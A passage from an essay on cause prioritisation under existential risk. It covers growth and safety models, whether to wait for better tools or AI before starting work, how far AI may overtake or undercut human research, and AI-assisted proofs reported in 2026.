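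If the later levels never become safe, humanity will eventually suffer a catastrophe however fast it grows, so faster growth can't make one more likely in the long run. Stopping doesn't help either, because humanity would then face the current yearly risk forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

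Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that later levels may be safer because safety is a luxury. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose by dying, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Technology may therefore make the world more dangerous at first and safer later. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer.

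In their simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. The risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year today and is growing by 2 per cent a year. If technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years, humanity avoids the risk it would have faced during those years:

0.001 × ∫ e^(0.02t) dt, from t = 0 to t = 10, which is about 0.011

This multiplies the chance of survival by about 1.011, raising it by 0.7 percentage points.

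We can put this result into the million-year example. A ten-year advancement with a fixed end date is worth 90 units because humanity reaches each stage sooner, while multiplying the chance of survival by 1.011 is worth about 89,000. So if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right, growth can be extremely valuable, but almost all of that value comes from making humanity more likely to survive rather than from arriving early. Growth also has to compete with direct ways of reducing risk. If a smaller group could raise the chance of survival by the same 0.7 percentage points by making nuclear war less likely, ten years of the whole world's progress would be a very inefficient way to do it.

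The result also depends on all technologies speeding up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed timetable and accelerating dangerous technology reduces humanity's chance of long-term survival to zero. This is one reason to favour differential technology development, speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones.

Governments also have to respond well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly assume that a planner makes the best trade-off between consumption and safety, though the planner may care little about the distant future. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an earlier draft, a commenter objected that countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. If that fear is the main cause, greater wealth may do little to reduce the danger.

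The danger may also come from inventing new technologies rather than from living with them. Suppose each major invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe. Inventing faster would not change the total risk, because humanity would still go through the same number of inventions, but stopping altogether would reduce it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth could raise or lower this kind of risk, depending on the details.

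In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) concluded that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good reason to doubt that slowing everything down would make people safer, but not a reason to doubt targeted safety work. Another economic model, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), implies that even a small chance of catastrophe from AI justifies substantial spending on AI safety.

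### Science that helps and endangers people

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, compared the world as it is with one in which science stops for a year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but it may also bring forward a "time of perils" in which many more people can engineer deadly viruses. The pause delays this period by a year, but everyone later misses some of the income and health that the year's research would have brought.

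Clancy estimated the size of the danger from a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. About half were superforecasters, who have good records at predicting events over short periods, and the rest were experts in the relevant subjects. He inferred from their answers that superforecasters expected engineered pandemics to kill an extra 0.0021 per cent of people a year during the time of perils, while experts expected 0.0385 per cent.

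Clancy measured the benefit of science against giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. In his preferred version of the model, a dollar spent on science does 69 times as much good if there is no time of perils. The multiple falls to 68 with the superforecasters' figure and 48 with the experts'. The harms match the benefits only when the added deaths reach about 0.13 per cent of the population a year (0.15 per cent in a simpler version), which is more than ten million people in a world of eight billion. If engineered pandemics can kill many people but can't end civilisation, the benefits of faster science clearly outweigh the harms.

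Including the risk of extinction changes the result. The experts' forecasts implied a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent during the time of perils. At that level, pausing science is better in Clancy's preferred version if the future beyond the present era is worth more than 95 years of the world's current welfare. The superforecasters' estimate of the risk was more than a hundred times lower, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 years.

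A longtermist will probably think the future is worth more than either threshold. If humanity lasts a million years (the typical lifespan of a species) and life never gets better than it is now, the future is worth about a million years of current welfare, which is about fifty times the higher threshold.

Clancy nevertheless supports faster science. He thinks there is a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. If the experts are right, he still sees a 50 per cent chance that the dangerous discoveries have already happened, so that a pause would come too late, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science would shorten the time of perils by producing defences sooner. Extinction risk makes faster science a mistake only if all three of these possibilities are false, and by his estimates the chance of that is about 6 per cent (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5).

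A 6 per cent chance is too large for a longtermist to ignore. If the experts' extinction risk has only a one-in-sixteen chance of applying, the 95-year threshold rises to roughly 1,500 years, still far below a million. But Clancy's figures also imply a 6 per cent chance that the experts are right and faster science makes extinction less likely. The long-run value of faster science depends on which of these effects is larger, and the gains in income and health barely affect the answer.

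Clancy is reluctant to take the calculation this far because he distrusts models that extrapolate well beyond historical experience. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and pursuing both, with somewhat more weight on speed. This is sensible for a funder with a large budget and separate projects for each goal, but less helpful to one person who has to choose between them.

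### Whether futures are either very good or worthless

So far the case for direction has relied mostly on survival. Bostrom's maxipok rule goes further and makes avoiding existential catastrophe the only goal. This is reasonable if nearly all likely futures are either very good or close to worthless, because improving a future that was already going well would then do little good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, calls this assumption about likely futures Dichotomy and argues against it.

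The paper splits the long-run impact of an action into two parts:

impact = (P − P₀) × K₀ + P × (K − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if someone takes the action, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. P₀ and K₀ are the same quantities if the person wastes the opportunity. The first term in the sum is the value of making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the value of making the future better if humanity survives.

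Suppose terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future without the government is worth 100, the sum is:

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4

People who follow maxipok would choose the world government, because losing 5 per cent of the future's value isn't an existential catastrophe, and would end up with a worse expected future.

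Defenders of Dichotomy can resist this in several ways. One is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible path. People might learn what is truly valuable and, once they were rich enough to satisfy their selfish wants, spend the rest of their wealth on it. In that case a flawed world government would matter much less, because later generations would correct its flaws.

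The Forethought paper replies that an immortal dictator might learn what was good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Selfish desires may also have no limit. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all. People who sincerely want to do good can still be wrong about what is good, and might, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to a god who doesn't exist.

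Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and any civilisation that survives and does reasonably well may get close to it. For example, a hundred billion happy people might live in freedom, without war, on an Earth whose wildlife has recovered. Hardly anyone would give up that world for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction, which may mean that it is already near the limit.

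But the badness of suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit. A future full of agony seems about ten times worse with ten times as many victims. Futures in which humanity survives could then differ enormously in how bad they are, which contradicts Dichotomy. If the value of good outcomes has a low limit but the badness of bad ones has none, even a tiny chance of a vast and terrible future could make humanity's survival bad on average, a conclusion no defender of maxipok wants.

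Another argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be more than a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A pleasant but ordinary civilisation would then be worth almost nothing compared with the best one. There is some evidence for this in Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. But most people would probably prefer ten years as good as their best experiences so far to three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten years of nothing. The Forethought paper leaves the question open because human experience may be a poor guide to what other minds could enjoy.

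Even if the best use of resources is vastly better than the others, people may not all choose the same use. Suppose different groups divide up the galaxy, and those pursuing what is most valuable control 30 per cent of it. The future would then be worth about 30 per cent of the best possible future. A different division could make it worth 10 or 60 per cent, so the middle range that Dichotomy rules out is quite possible. People may also be able to influence the division beforehand. This seems to me the paper's most persuasive argument, because it doesn't depend on settling what is valuable.

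The paper's other general argument is that nobody should be confident about any of this. If we average a forecast in which every future is excellent or worthless with one that includes everything in between, the result still includes intermediate futures. The exception is if the best futures are much better when Dichotomy is true, because that possibility could then dominate the average. The paper replies that comparing values across moral theories in this way tends to give all the weight to whichever theory promises the most extreme benefits.

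Survival remains just as important, because a permanent 5 per cent improvement matters only if there is a future to improve. The improvement must also last, and many people doubt that it would. The Forethought paper suggests, however, that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, so choices people make this century could have permanent effects.

The paper therefore recommends working on "grand challenges", where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. Its examples include the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space. In the million-year example, one part in a thousand is worth 8,000 units. To match that only by reaching every stage sooner, people would have to bring all progress forward by almost 900 years.

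## Work that a coming technology will soon do better

A chemist may accept that direction matters more than speed and still think her screening is worth finishing. Whether she is right depends on OVERTAKING, the premise that AI will soon make such work redundant. Bostrom's advice to leave timeless questions to more capable successors also relies on this premise. The first of several attempts to work out when it holds was a half-serious paper about slow computers.

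### When waiting gets the work done sooner

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when a researcher with a long calculation should go to the beach instead of starting it. They assumed that a fixed budget buys one computer, and that the speed of the computer it can buy doubles every 18 months. Suppose a calculation would take T months on today's machine, and the researcher waits s months before buying one. The total time is:

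s + T × 2^(−s/18)

Waiting one month delays the start by a month but cuts the running time by about 3.8 per cent. If the calculation would take 60 months, that cut saves 2.3 months, so the researcher would finish sooner by waiting. If it would take 20 months, the cut saves less than one month, and the researcher should start now. The two effects balance when the running time T is 18/ln 2 months, or about 26 months.

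For anything longer, the best wait is 26 × ln(T/26) months. With T = 60, the wait is about 22 months, and the researcher finishes after about 48.

| Months of waiting | Months of computing | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 12 | 38 | 50 |
| 22 | 26 | 48 |
| 36 | 15 | 51 |
| 52 | 8 | 60 |

The table also shows that moderate errors in timing make little difference. Someone who waits a year too long still finishes well ahead of someone who started immediately, and the advantage disappears only after 52 months of waiting.

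Andrew Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applies the same reasoning to space travel. A crew that sets out for another star today may be overtaken by a faster ship launched later. In A. E. van Vogt's story *Far Centaurus* (1944), travellers spend 500 years reaching a star system, only to find that people who left after them have already settled it. If every crew expects to be overtaken, nobody leaves, which Kennedy called an incentive trap. He showed that there is nevertheless a best time to leave, when a crew would arrive before any that left earlier or later. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his figures for a journey of six light years. If growth continues at about 1.4 per cent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, when the trip would take 145 years.

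The answer depends heavily on the growth rate. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, found that top speeds grew by 4.7 per cent a year from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe, doubling every 15 years. At that rate, a crew facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. A crew whose journey would already take less than about 22 years should leave now. The same rule applies to computers, but their doubling time is shorter.

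### What the waiting models leave out

Both models assume the improvement will happen anyway. This is reasonable for one astronomer, whose purchase hardly affects the computer industry. But if every customer waited, chip makers would have no income to spend on developing faster chips, and a civilisation that never built starships would probably not get much better at building them.

Unfinished work also has no value in these models. Suppose the researcher with the 60-month calculation can afford two computers. She starts now and moves the calculation to a better machine after 22 months. The new machine is 2.3 times as fast and completes the remaining work in about 16 months, so she finishes after 38 months instead of the 48 it would take if she waited for the new machine to start. Starting early helps if she can carry the work over, but 22 months of early computing brings the result forward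 by only nine or ten months. If running the first machine takes up her own time, she should also consider what else she could do with that time.

Nobody knows the growth rate in advance, either. *Simulations* (2012), a paper on the misuse of computer models in science, gives the same 26-month rule but warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving the day the researcher began to wait, and she kept to her plan, she would finish after 82 months. The plan saves 12 months if the forecast is right and loses 22 if it is completely wrong, so she would need to be about 65 per cent sure of the forecast for waiting to be worthwhile. In practice she would notice the lack of progress and start earlier, so waiting is safer than this calculation implies.

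Kennedy was more worried about people who wait for a breakthrough. In a closing passage that the website Centauri Dreams quotes, he argued that overall growth is the sum of growth in many connected sectors, so a discovery in any one of them is unlikely to change the total much. He thought it wrong to delay a departure in the hope of a breakthrough.

Finally, the models account only for when the work is finished. If someone needs the answer in month 40, a plan that delivers it in month 48 is useless, however efficient it is.

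### Questions that can't wait for better researchers

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, February 2026) argues that researchers in AI strategy should favour questions that nobody can "punt", or leave until later, even when some of the postponed questions matter more in the end. AI strategy studies how the arrival of advanced AI might unfold and what people should do about it. The field has more open questions than its researchers can handle, but at some point AI, together with growing human interest, will give it far more capacity. A paper written today could then turn out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seems, unless somebody uses it before that point or it helps AI to do such research sooner or better.

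They define an early period that ends a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. Their rough guess is that this will take five years, with a range from 1.5 to 15. They then sort the questions in each of several areas.

| Area | Worth studying now | Can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
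| AI safety | Dangers from systems that come before superintelligence | Plans for controlling agents of almost unlimited intelligence |
| Coups | Coups that could happen soon, and coalitions against later ones | Direct defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible |
| Space | Basic concepts and a rough idea of what might happen | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
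| AI welfare | When AI systems might first deserve moral concern | Exactly how companies should respond to each kind of self-report from an AI |

They also want more work on which early decisions will be hard to reverse, and on which institutional checks and balances will stop working as AI spreads, since people would have to repair those checks in advance.

As exceptions to this rule, Vaintrob and colleagues recommend a low-effort first attempt at most postponed questions, in case they have misjudged what can wait. They would also continue some very abstract work, such as studying how beings of vastly different abilities could live together well. That question may take many years of sequential thinking, which a larger workforce can't shorten. They also suspect that AI will be able to do research within existing concepts before it can invent good new ones, so people who clarify the concepts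 now may be useful for longer.

Even during very rapid AI progress, people who wait a little longer will always have more and better research available. Vaintrob and colleagues accept this and say that people should keep postponing whatever they can during that period. In the computer model, the reason to wait disappears once the remaining work takes less than 26 months, but in AI strategy it lasts until somebody has to make a decision.

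### How much to discount work that AI may overtake

Ord replied in a comment on the post that the argument would succeed if people knew for certain which topics would receive more than 100 times as much work before anyone needed the results. They don't know this, and he showed how much the uncertainty matters.

Suppose there is a probability p that AI does all this extra work in time, leaving today's contribution with about 1 per cent of its apparent value. Otherwise no significant help comes, and the contribution keeps its full value. The expected share that survives is:

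(1 − p) + 0.01 × p

This is roughly 1 − p unless p is very close to 1, so the work loses about half its value when p is 50 per cent and about nine-tenths when p is 90 per cent.

A factor of two is often too small to decide what someone should do, because a person may be much more useful on one topic than another. A researcher might achieve three times as much on space governance as on near-term AI law. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of overtaking the work on space and no chance of overtaking the work on law, she should stay with space, since half of three is more than one. If the chance for space is 90 per cent, she should switch to law. Ord concluded that people should treat the chance of overtaking as one consideration when choosing a topic, and shouldn't rule any topic out because of it.

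He then considered how a whole field should divide its effort. He assumed logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value. The value of adding one more researcher to a topic is then proportional to 1/x, where x is the number already working on it, and after the discount it is proportional to (1 − p)/x. The field does best when this value is the same for every topic, because otherwise it could gain by moving a researcher from one topic to another. So the number of researchers on each topic should be proportional to 1 − p.

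If a field has 160 researchers and three equally important topics, with 0, 50 and 90 per cent chances that AI will overtake the work, it should assign them 100, 50 and 10 people respectively. More than a third of the field would still work on questions that AI may well answer later, which is much more effort than the low-effort first attempts that Vaintrob and colleagues had in mind.

This result depends partly on the assumption of logarithmic returns, under which the first small amount of effort on any topic is enormously valuable. The formula therefore never implies that a field should abandon a topic completely, even at 99.9 per cent. Ord pointed to a different simplification, that AI provides either overwhelming help or almost none, and wasn't sure how best to relax it.

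Cotton-Barratt agreed with the mathematics but had two objections. The first was that a discount may be the wrong way to think about the problem. If work on a late question matters only when AI help fails to arrive, researchers should picture that situation and ask how much they could achieve in it. He expected that world to be in worse shape, which could make human effort either more or less effective. If it made the effort five times as effective, a question with a 90 per cent chance of being overtaken by AI would keep half its value instead of a tenth. His second objection was that people might be able to make timely AI help more likely.

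Cotton-Barratt's second objection was to Ord's claim that it's hard to justify a probability above 90 per cent. He thought that in a period of enormous technological progress, some useful tasks would become so easy, so long before anyone needed them, that 90 per cent would be a safe estimate. He suggested that people living before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the moon.

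Ord accepted that imagining the world without AI help is technically correct, and that influencing whether the help arrives could be important. He still thought few questions would pass 90 per cent, because outside researchers might lack access to the best tools and people might need the analysis early, so that the ideas have time to spread. AI might also become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy.

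Cotton-Barratt and Ord still disagree about which future to treat as the default. Cotton-Barratt starts from one in which AI improves strategic thinking in good time and then considers exceptions, though he wouldn't rely on it entirely. Ord gives that future no special status. He takes a similar view of dates in *Broad Timelines*, arguing that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters most for how people divide the work among themselves.

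Raising the probability from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the surviving value from about 11 per cent to about 2 per cent, while raising it from 50 to 59 per cent hardly changes the value. Anyone who wants to drop a topic altogether therefore has to defend a probability very close to 100 per cent.

### What happened to famous mathematical problems in 2026

Mathematics now provides some evidence of what it looks like when a technology overtakes human work. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and is Haggstrom's example of a problem that mathematicians obviously think worth their time.

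He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof is correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted it.

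Progress was abrupt towards the end. In August, Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but it produced a new result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are the points the hypothesis describes. Anthropic presented that result as an example of AI extending mathematicians' earlier ideas. Claude is the only named author of the paper (Claude, 2026), but a member of staff had posed the problem and guided the investigation. Someone who judged in August that AI could not yet prove the hypothesis would have been right, but only for about three more months. This is some evidence against Kennedy's view that sudden leaps are too unlikely to plan around.

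The other famous case is the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each. It concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. In September OpenAI, another AI company, published a proof that these equations can break down and produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced their own solution, which *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes as stronger than OpenAI's.

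The outcome is harsh for people who had spent years trying to settle the Riemann hypothesis themselves. A mathematician who had been two years from a proof would now add nothing to our knowledge of whether the hypothesis is true. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours. Even a flawless draft would not have given us the answer any sooner.

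Record-breaking work is also vulnerable to being overtaken, because AI shortens the time a record stands. *Simulations* had already noted that records such as the largest known prime and the largest simulation don't last long, and that record-size simulations usually have limited scientific impact.

People who had developed methods did better. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta Magazine that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The argument also depends directly on Mathlib, which many people built definition by definition. Much of that work was incremental, and probably few of the people who did it expected a machine to use it this way.

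Still, this shows only that the earlier work was valuable as a whole, not what one more paper in 2024 was worth. Claude might have managed without any particular recent lemma, or rediscovered it. Nobody can easily check, because the proof is too long for a person to read. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the ideas will take years. Specialists in the field therefore have plenty to do, at least until AI becomes good at explaining proofs as well as finding them.

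Expertise also mattered during the work. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, and years of study evidently helped with the hardest problem. But many lesser problems needed almost no human guidance. Most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt.

These results should raise anyone's estimate of p for mathematics, where a computer can check answers and researchers need no laboratory. They are weaker evidence about AI strategy, because no program can check whether a plan for governing AI is wise. The gap between engineering and philosophy that Ord worried about could persist even after AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis.

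### Unfinished work as material for later AI

Under Ord's formula, work that AI overtakes is worth about 1 per cent of its apparent value. Some researchers think the true figure is much higher, because people can hand unfinished work over to AI, just as the researcher with two computers could transfer her calculation.

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post, makes this argument about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Some theoretical approaches would take human researchers decades to turn into practical methods. The post argues that work on them is still useful if powerful AI is only a few years away, because somebody will have to tell the first AI systems that do research what to work on. An incomplete theory gives those systems a direction that human experts have already judged promising, and without one, people would have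 to rely more on the AI's own judgement. The post applies this mainly to abstract subjects such as decision theory, since methods for monitoring current AI models may be useful before AI takes over the research.

One of several problems commenters raised was that AI will pursue a theory only if the people who control the AI choose it, so a researcher whose approach the leading companies don't respect may be wasting her time. Another commenter replied that these companies sell access to nearly their best models, so she could direct the AI herself. But companies could later restrict access as their models become more dangerous, or keep most of their computing power for their own projects. If progress speeds up enough, outsiders who are only 90 days behind could be using far weaker systems.

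A more basic objection was that a half-finished theory may be wrong, and AI researchers who develop it very quickly could entrench a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. The same commenter suspected some motivated reasoning, since people who have spent years on a theory want to believe it will still matter. The commenter accepted that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful.

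*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, also from 2025, explains why people's estimates differ so much. In the additive model, human and AI research add up. If people contribute 10 units and AI contributes 1,000, an eleventh human unit increases the total by about 0.1 per cent. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge the AI's work, so their understanding determines how much they get out of it. If 10 units of understanding multiply an AI effort of 100, the total is 1,000, and an eleventh unit raises it to 1,100. That is an increase of 10 per cent, about a hundred times the increase in the additive model.

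Alpöge's months of work with Claude look multiplicative, while the results from single prompts look closer to additive. Both patterns appeared in the same subject within two months, so the right model seems to depend on how hard the problem is for current AI and may therefore change. One commenter on the post doubted that human supervision would be a bottleneck for long and preferred work on checking and controlling AI systems, because it would let people use stronger models safely on every problem at once. The post's author replied that nobody can measure the safety of such models without the fundamental research that this plan would postpone.

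We can include all this in Ord's formula by replacing 0.01 with c, the share of a contribution's value that survives when AI overtakes it:

(1 − p) + c × p

With p at 90 per cent, raising c from 0.01 to 0.3 increases the surviving value from 11 to 37 per cent. If understanding multiplies what AI can do, c could be greater than one, and the prospect of powerful AI would be a reason to do more of the work now. If the work misleads the AI, c is negative. People who agree that AI will almost certainly overtake a project can therefore disagree about whether to continue it if their estimates of c differ.

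For the chemist, c depends partly on which results she passes on. If she passes on only the promising molecules, her list will be of little use to an AI that screens everything again in two years. If she also records the failures, with the exact conditions of each test, the AI can learn from them, which helps most where such data is expensive to produce. The commenter who discussed ageing research made the same point about studies that follow people for decades, since AI can continue the work of human researchers only if somebody has been collecting the data.

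## Whether a coming technology makes other work pointless

AI might overtake the chemist's screening because the two compete directly. Some people now go further and think AI will arrive so soon, and matter so much, that there is little point in working on malaria, farm animals or nuclear weapons either. Their conclusion depends on the first two premises of the argument for steering, ARRIVAL and DOMINANCE.

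The argument that AI makes other work pointless also conflates two claims. AI undercuts a project if it makes the project less useful, and outweighs a project if the project is as useful as ever but the same effort would achieve more on AI. Suppose a malaria programme would do 100 units of good, and the same money spent on AI safety would do 300. AI then outweighs the programme. But if AI is about to wipe out malaria, and the programme will do only 10 units of good before then, AI undercuts it.

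The difference matters most to people who can't easily switch to working on AI. A malaria nurse with no talent for AI policy can ignore the 300 units, since she could never have produced them. But if AI makes her work much less useful, she should look for something else, whether or not it involves AI.

Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried to rebut the claim that AI undercuts nearly all other work. A commenter replied that they had left out the main reason for favouring AI, that it is more important. Clatterbuck agreed that if AI always outweighed other projects and never undercut them, the question of undercutting would hardly matter, but she doubted that this was the case.

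Another commenter suggested a milder claim, that AI reduces the value of other work by 50 to 90 per cent. Even a reduction of that size could justify moving a lot of money. But Clatterbuck thought a single discount wouldn't be adequate, because AI can also make a problem worse or raise the stakes of decisions people make now.

Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that AI does most of a project's job and leaves it a tenth of its value, a 40 per cent chance that AI makes no difference, and a 20 per cent chance that AI worsens the problem so much that the project becomes three times as valuable. The project's expected value, as a multiple of what it was before, is:

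0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.04

The project is now worth slightly more, although AI has a good chance of making it nearly useless. Ord's discount for work that AI may overtake covers only the first two possibilities, while the third needs evidence in each case. A sceptical commenter pointed out that an idea that looked good before anyone considered AI will rarely look much better afterwards.

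### Three ways AI might undercut other causes

An optimist can argue that aligned AI will soon solve most of the problems people now work on. Clatterbuck and her colleagues reply that even five years of results before then would be worth having. They also ask how AI would solve these problems. Someone has to invent a solution, make it reliable, produce it and persuade people to use it, and intelligence helps with some of these steps much more than with others. For example, good treatments for HIV already exist, but political changes in the United States have removed much of the support for delivering them.

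They sort the obstacles into four kinds: scientific, economic, cultural and political. If a project faces all four, and AI has an independent 80 per cent chance of overcoming each, the chance that it overcomes them all is only about 41 per cent. AI may also help a project's opponents as well as its supporters. Meat companies, for example, will use AI to defend factory farming, though work against malaria faces no such lobby.

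Expecting an aligned AI to end factory farming also assumes that "aligned" means more than doing what people want. An AI that does what people want won't abolish factory farming while most people want cheap meat. It would need better moral views than its users have, and few alignment researchers are trying to build such an AI. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists other problems that would remain after alignment, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems and permanent mass unemployment.

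Clatterbuck and her colleagues admit that they may lack imagination, since a superintelligence might be persuasive enough to change cultures and governments too. They add that if AI will solve everything, it will also solve the problems of AI, which would make work on AI pointless too. This is a fair point about some AI research, but not about alignment, because nobody can safely leave the job of making AI trustworthy to an AI they can't yet trust.

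How much a possible catastrophe weakens the case for other work depends on how likely the catastrophe is. A pessimist can also conclude that other work is pointless, because if misaligned AI is going to kill everyone, nothing else people do will matter for long. Roughly the same is true of an all-out nuclear war, yet hardly anyone thinks the world should stop all other work until it has removed that risk.

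Suppose a health worker saves a child who would then live another 60 years, and there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone in five years. The expected benefit falls from 60 years of life to 54.5 (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5). If the chance of catastrophe is 90 per cent, it falls to 10.5. So the argument that AI makes other work pointless holds only for people who are very confident of disaster. Some bad outcomes, such as a permanent tyranny or far more factory farming, would leave people and animals alive, and work that helps prevent those outcomes becomes more important.

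The remaining argument is that people should save their money and wait, because AI will change the world so unpredictably that today's plans will become obsolete. People nearly always have some reason to wait for better information, but AI won't change everything. For example, whether chickens can suffer probably doesn't depend on it. A movement that stops work also loses its experienced staff, and may have nobody left to guide it when it is time to act.

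Not knowing whether AI will help or hinder a plan can be a reason to wait. Clatterbuck and her colleagues also argue that if people have no idea which it will do, the possibilities cancel out and the plan remains the best bet, but this doesn't quite follow if they can find out by waiting. Suppose a campaign would do 100 units of good now. In three years AI will have made it worth either 200 or nothing, with equal probability, and the funder will know which. If she waits, she can run the campaign in the good case and spend the money on something else worth 100 in the bad one, for an average of 150. Waiting is better even though the campaign's expected value hasn't changed. But if acting now would prevent more than 50 units of harm during those three years, she should act now. A foundation usually has more reason to wait than a campaigner, because money is easier to save for later than working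 time.

All three arguments treat AI as a single event on which everything of value in the future depends. In 1951 Bertrand Russell made a similar forecast about nuclear weapons, predicting that unless something unforeseeable happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. None of these happened, and ordinary diplomacy and conventional armies continued to matter. Russell's mistake is a reason to assign some probability to a future in which other work still has effects of its own, though it doesn't show that people are wrong about AI.

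### When AI outweighs other causes

Work on AI can matter more than other work even if the other work remains useful. Some longtermists argue for this reason that nearly all longtermists should work on AI. They want humanity to survive and wealth, knowledge and happiness to grow faster, and they think AI will largely determine both. They oppose spreading effort across several causes because they think no other cause has comparable stakes and that extra work on AI will remain very valuable even as more people join.

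This argument is weak on growth, as Ord's arithmetic shows, but much better on survival. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, about three times his figure for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. He has since changed the numbers slightly.

If a year of someone's work would remove the same tiny fraction of the risk from AI, pandemics or nuclear war, it would do three times as much good on AI as on pandemics, and a hundred times as much as on nuclear war. A virologist who is four times as effective on pandemics as on AI should therefore keep working on pandemics. To do more good on nuclear war than on AI, someone would have to be over a hundred times as effective on it, which is possible for a retired arms negotiator but not for many others.

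People disagree about these ratios. Those who most strongly favour work on AI think a pandemic could almost never cause extinction, since perhaps a thousand survivors could rebuild, and they challenge others to describe a convincing way it could. Critics reply that publishing a detailed plan for killing everyone would itself be dangerous, so the lack of public scenarios proves little.

The collapse of civilisation is also a danger, even without extinction. If the chance of collapse were 5 per cent and the chance of never recovering from it were 1 in 10, collapse would add half a percentage point of existential risk, five times Ord's figure for nuclear war. Even if civilisation recovered fully, the collapse could change who eventually builds AI and how carefully they build it.

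A donor who mainly cares about people alive today may reasonably prefer projects with nearly certain benefits this year to a tiny change in the odds of a catastrophe.

### Problems that people can't leave to later AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work, such as searching for drug candidates by hand, can wait for AI. But they reject the view that people should work on alignment and leave every other problem to superintelligence.

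Some problems will arrive before AI can solve them. For example, a group inside a government or an AI company might use moderately capable AI to seize power. Nobody could then ask a more capable AI to reverse the coup, because the group would control that AI too. People can postpone other problems. If countries agreed not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system for now, they would have time to get AI's help with governing space.

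The chance to influence a problem can also pass well before the problem arrives. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect the size of the drone armies they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one had stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly sixty years.

Time lags are another reason to start early. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, and faster research may not speed up the negotiations much. If superintelligence arrives in the middle of a president's term, voters will already have chosen who makes the decisions. The president will also rely on what she already knows about AI, since there may be little time to learn more.

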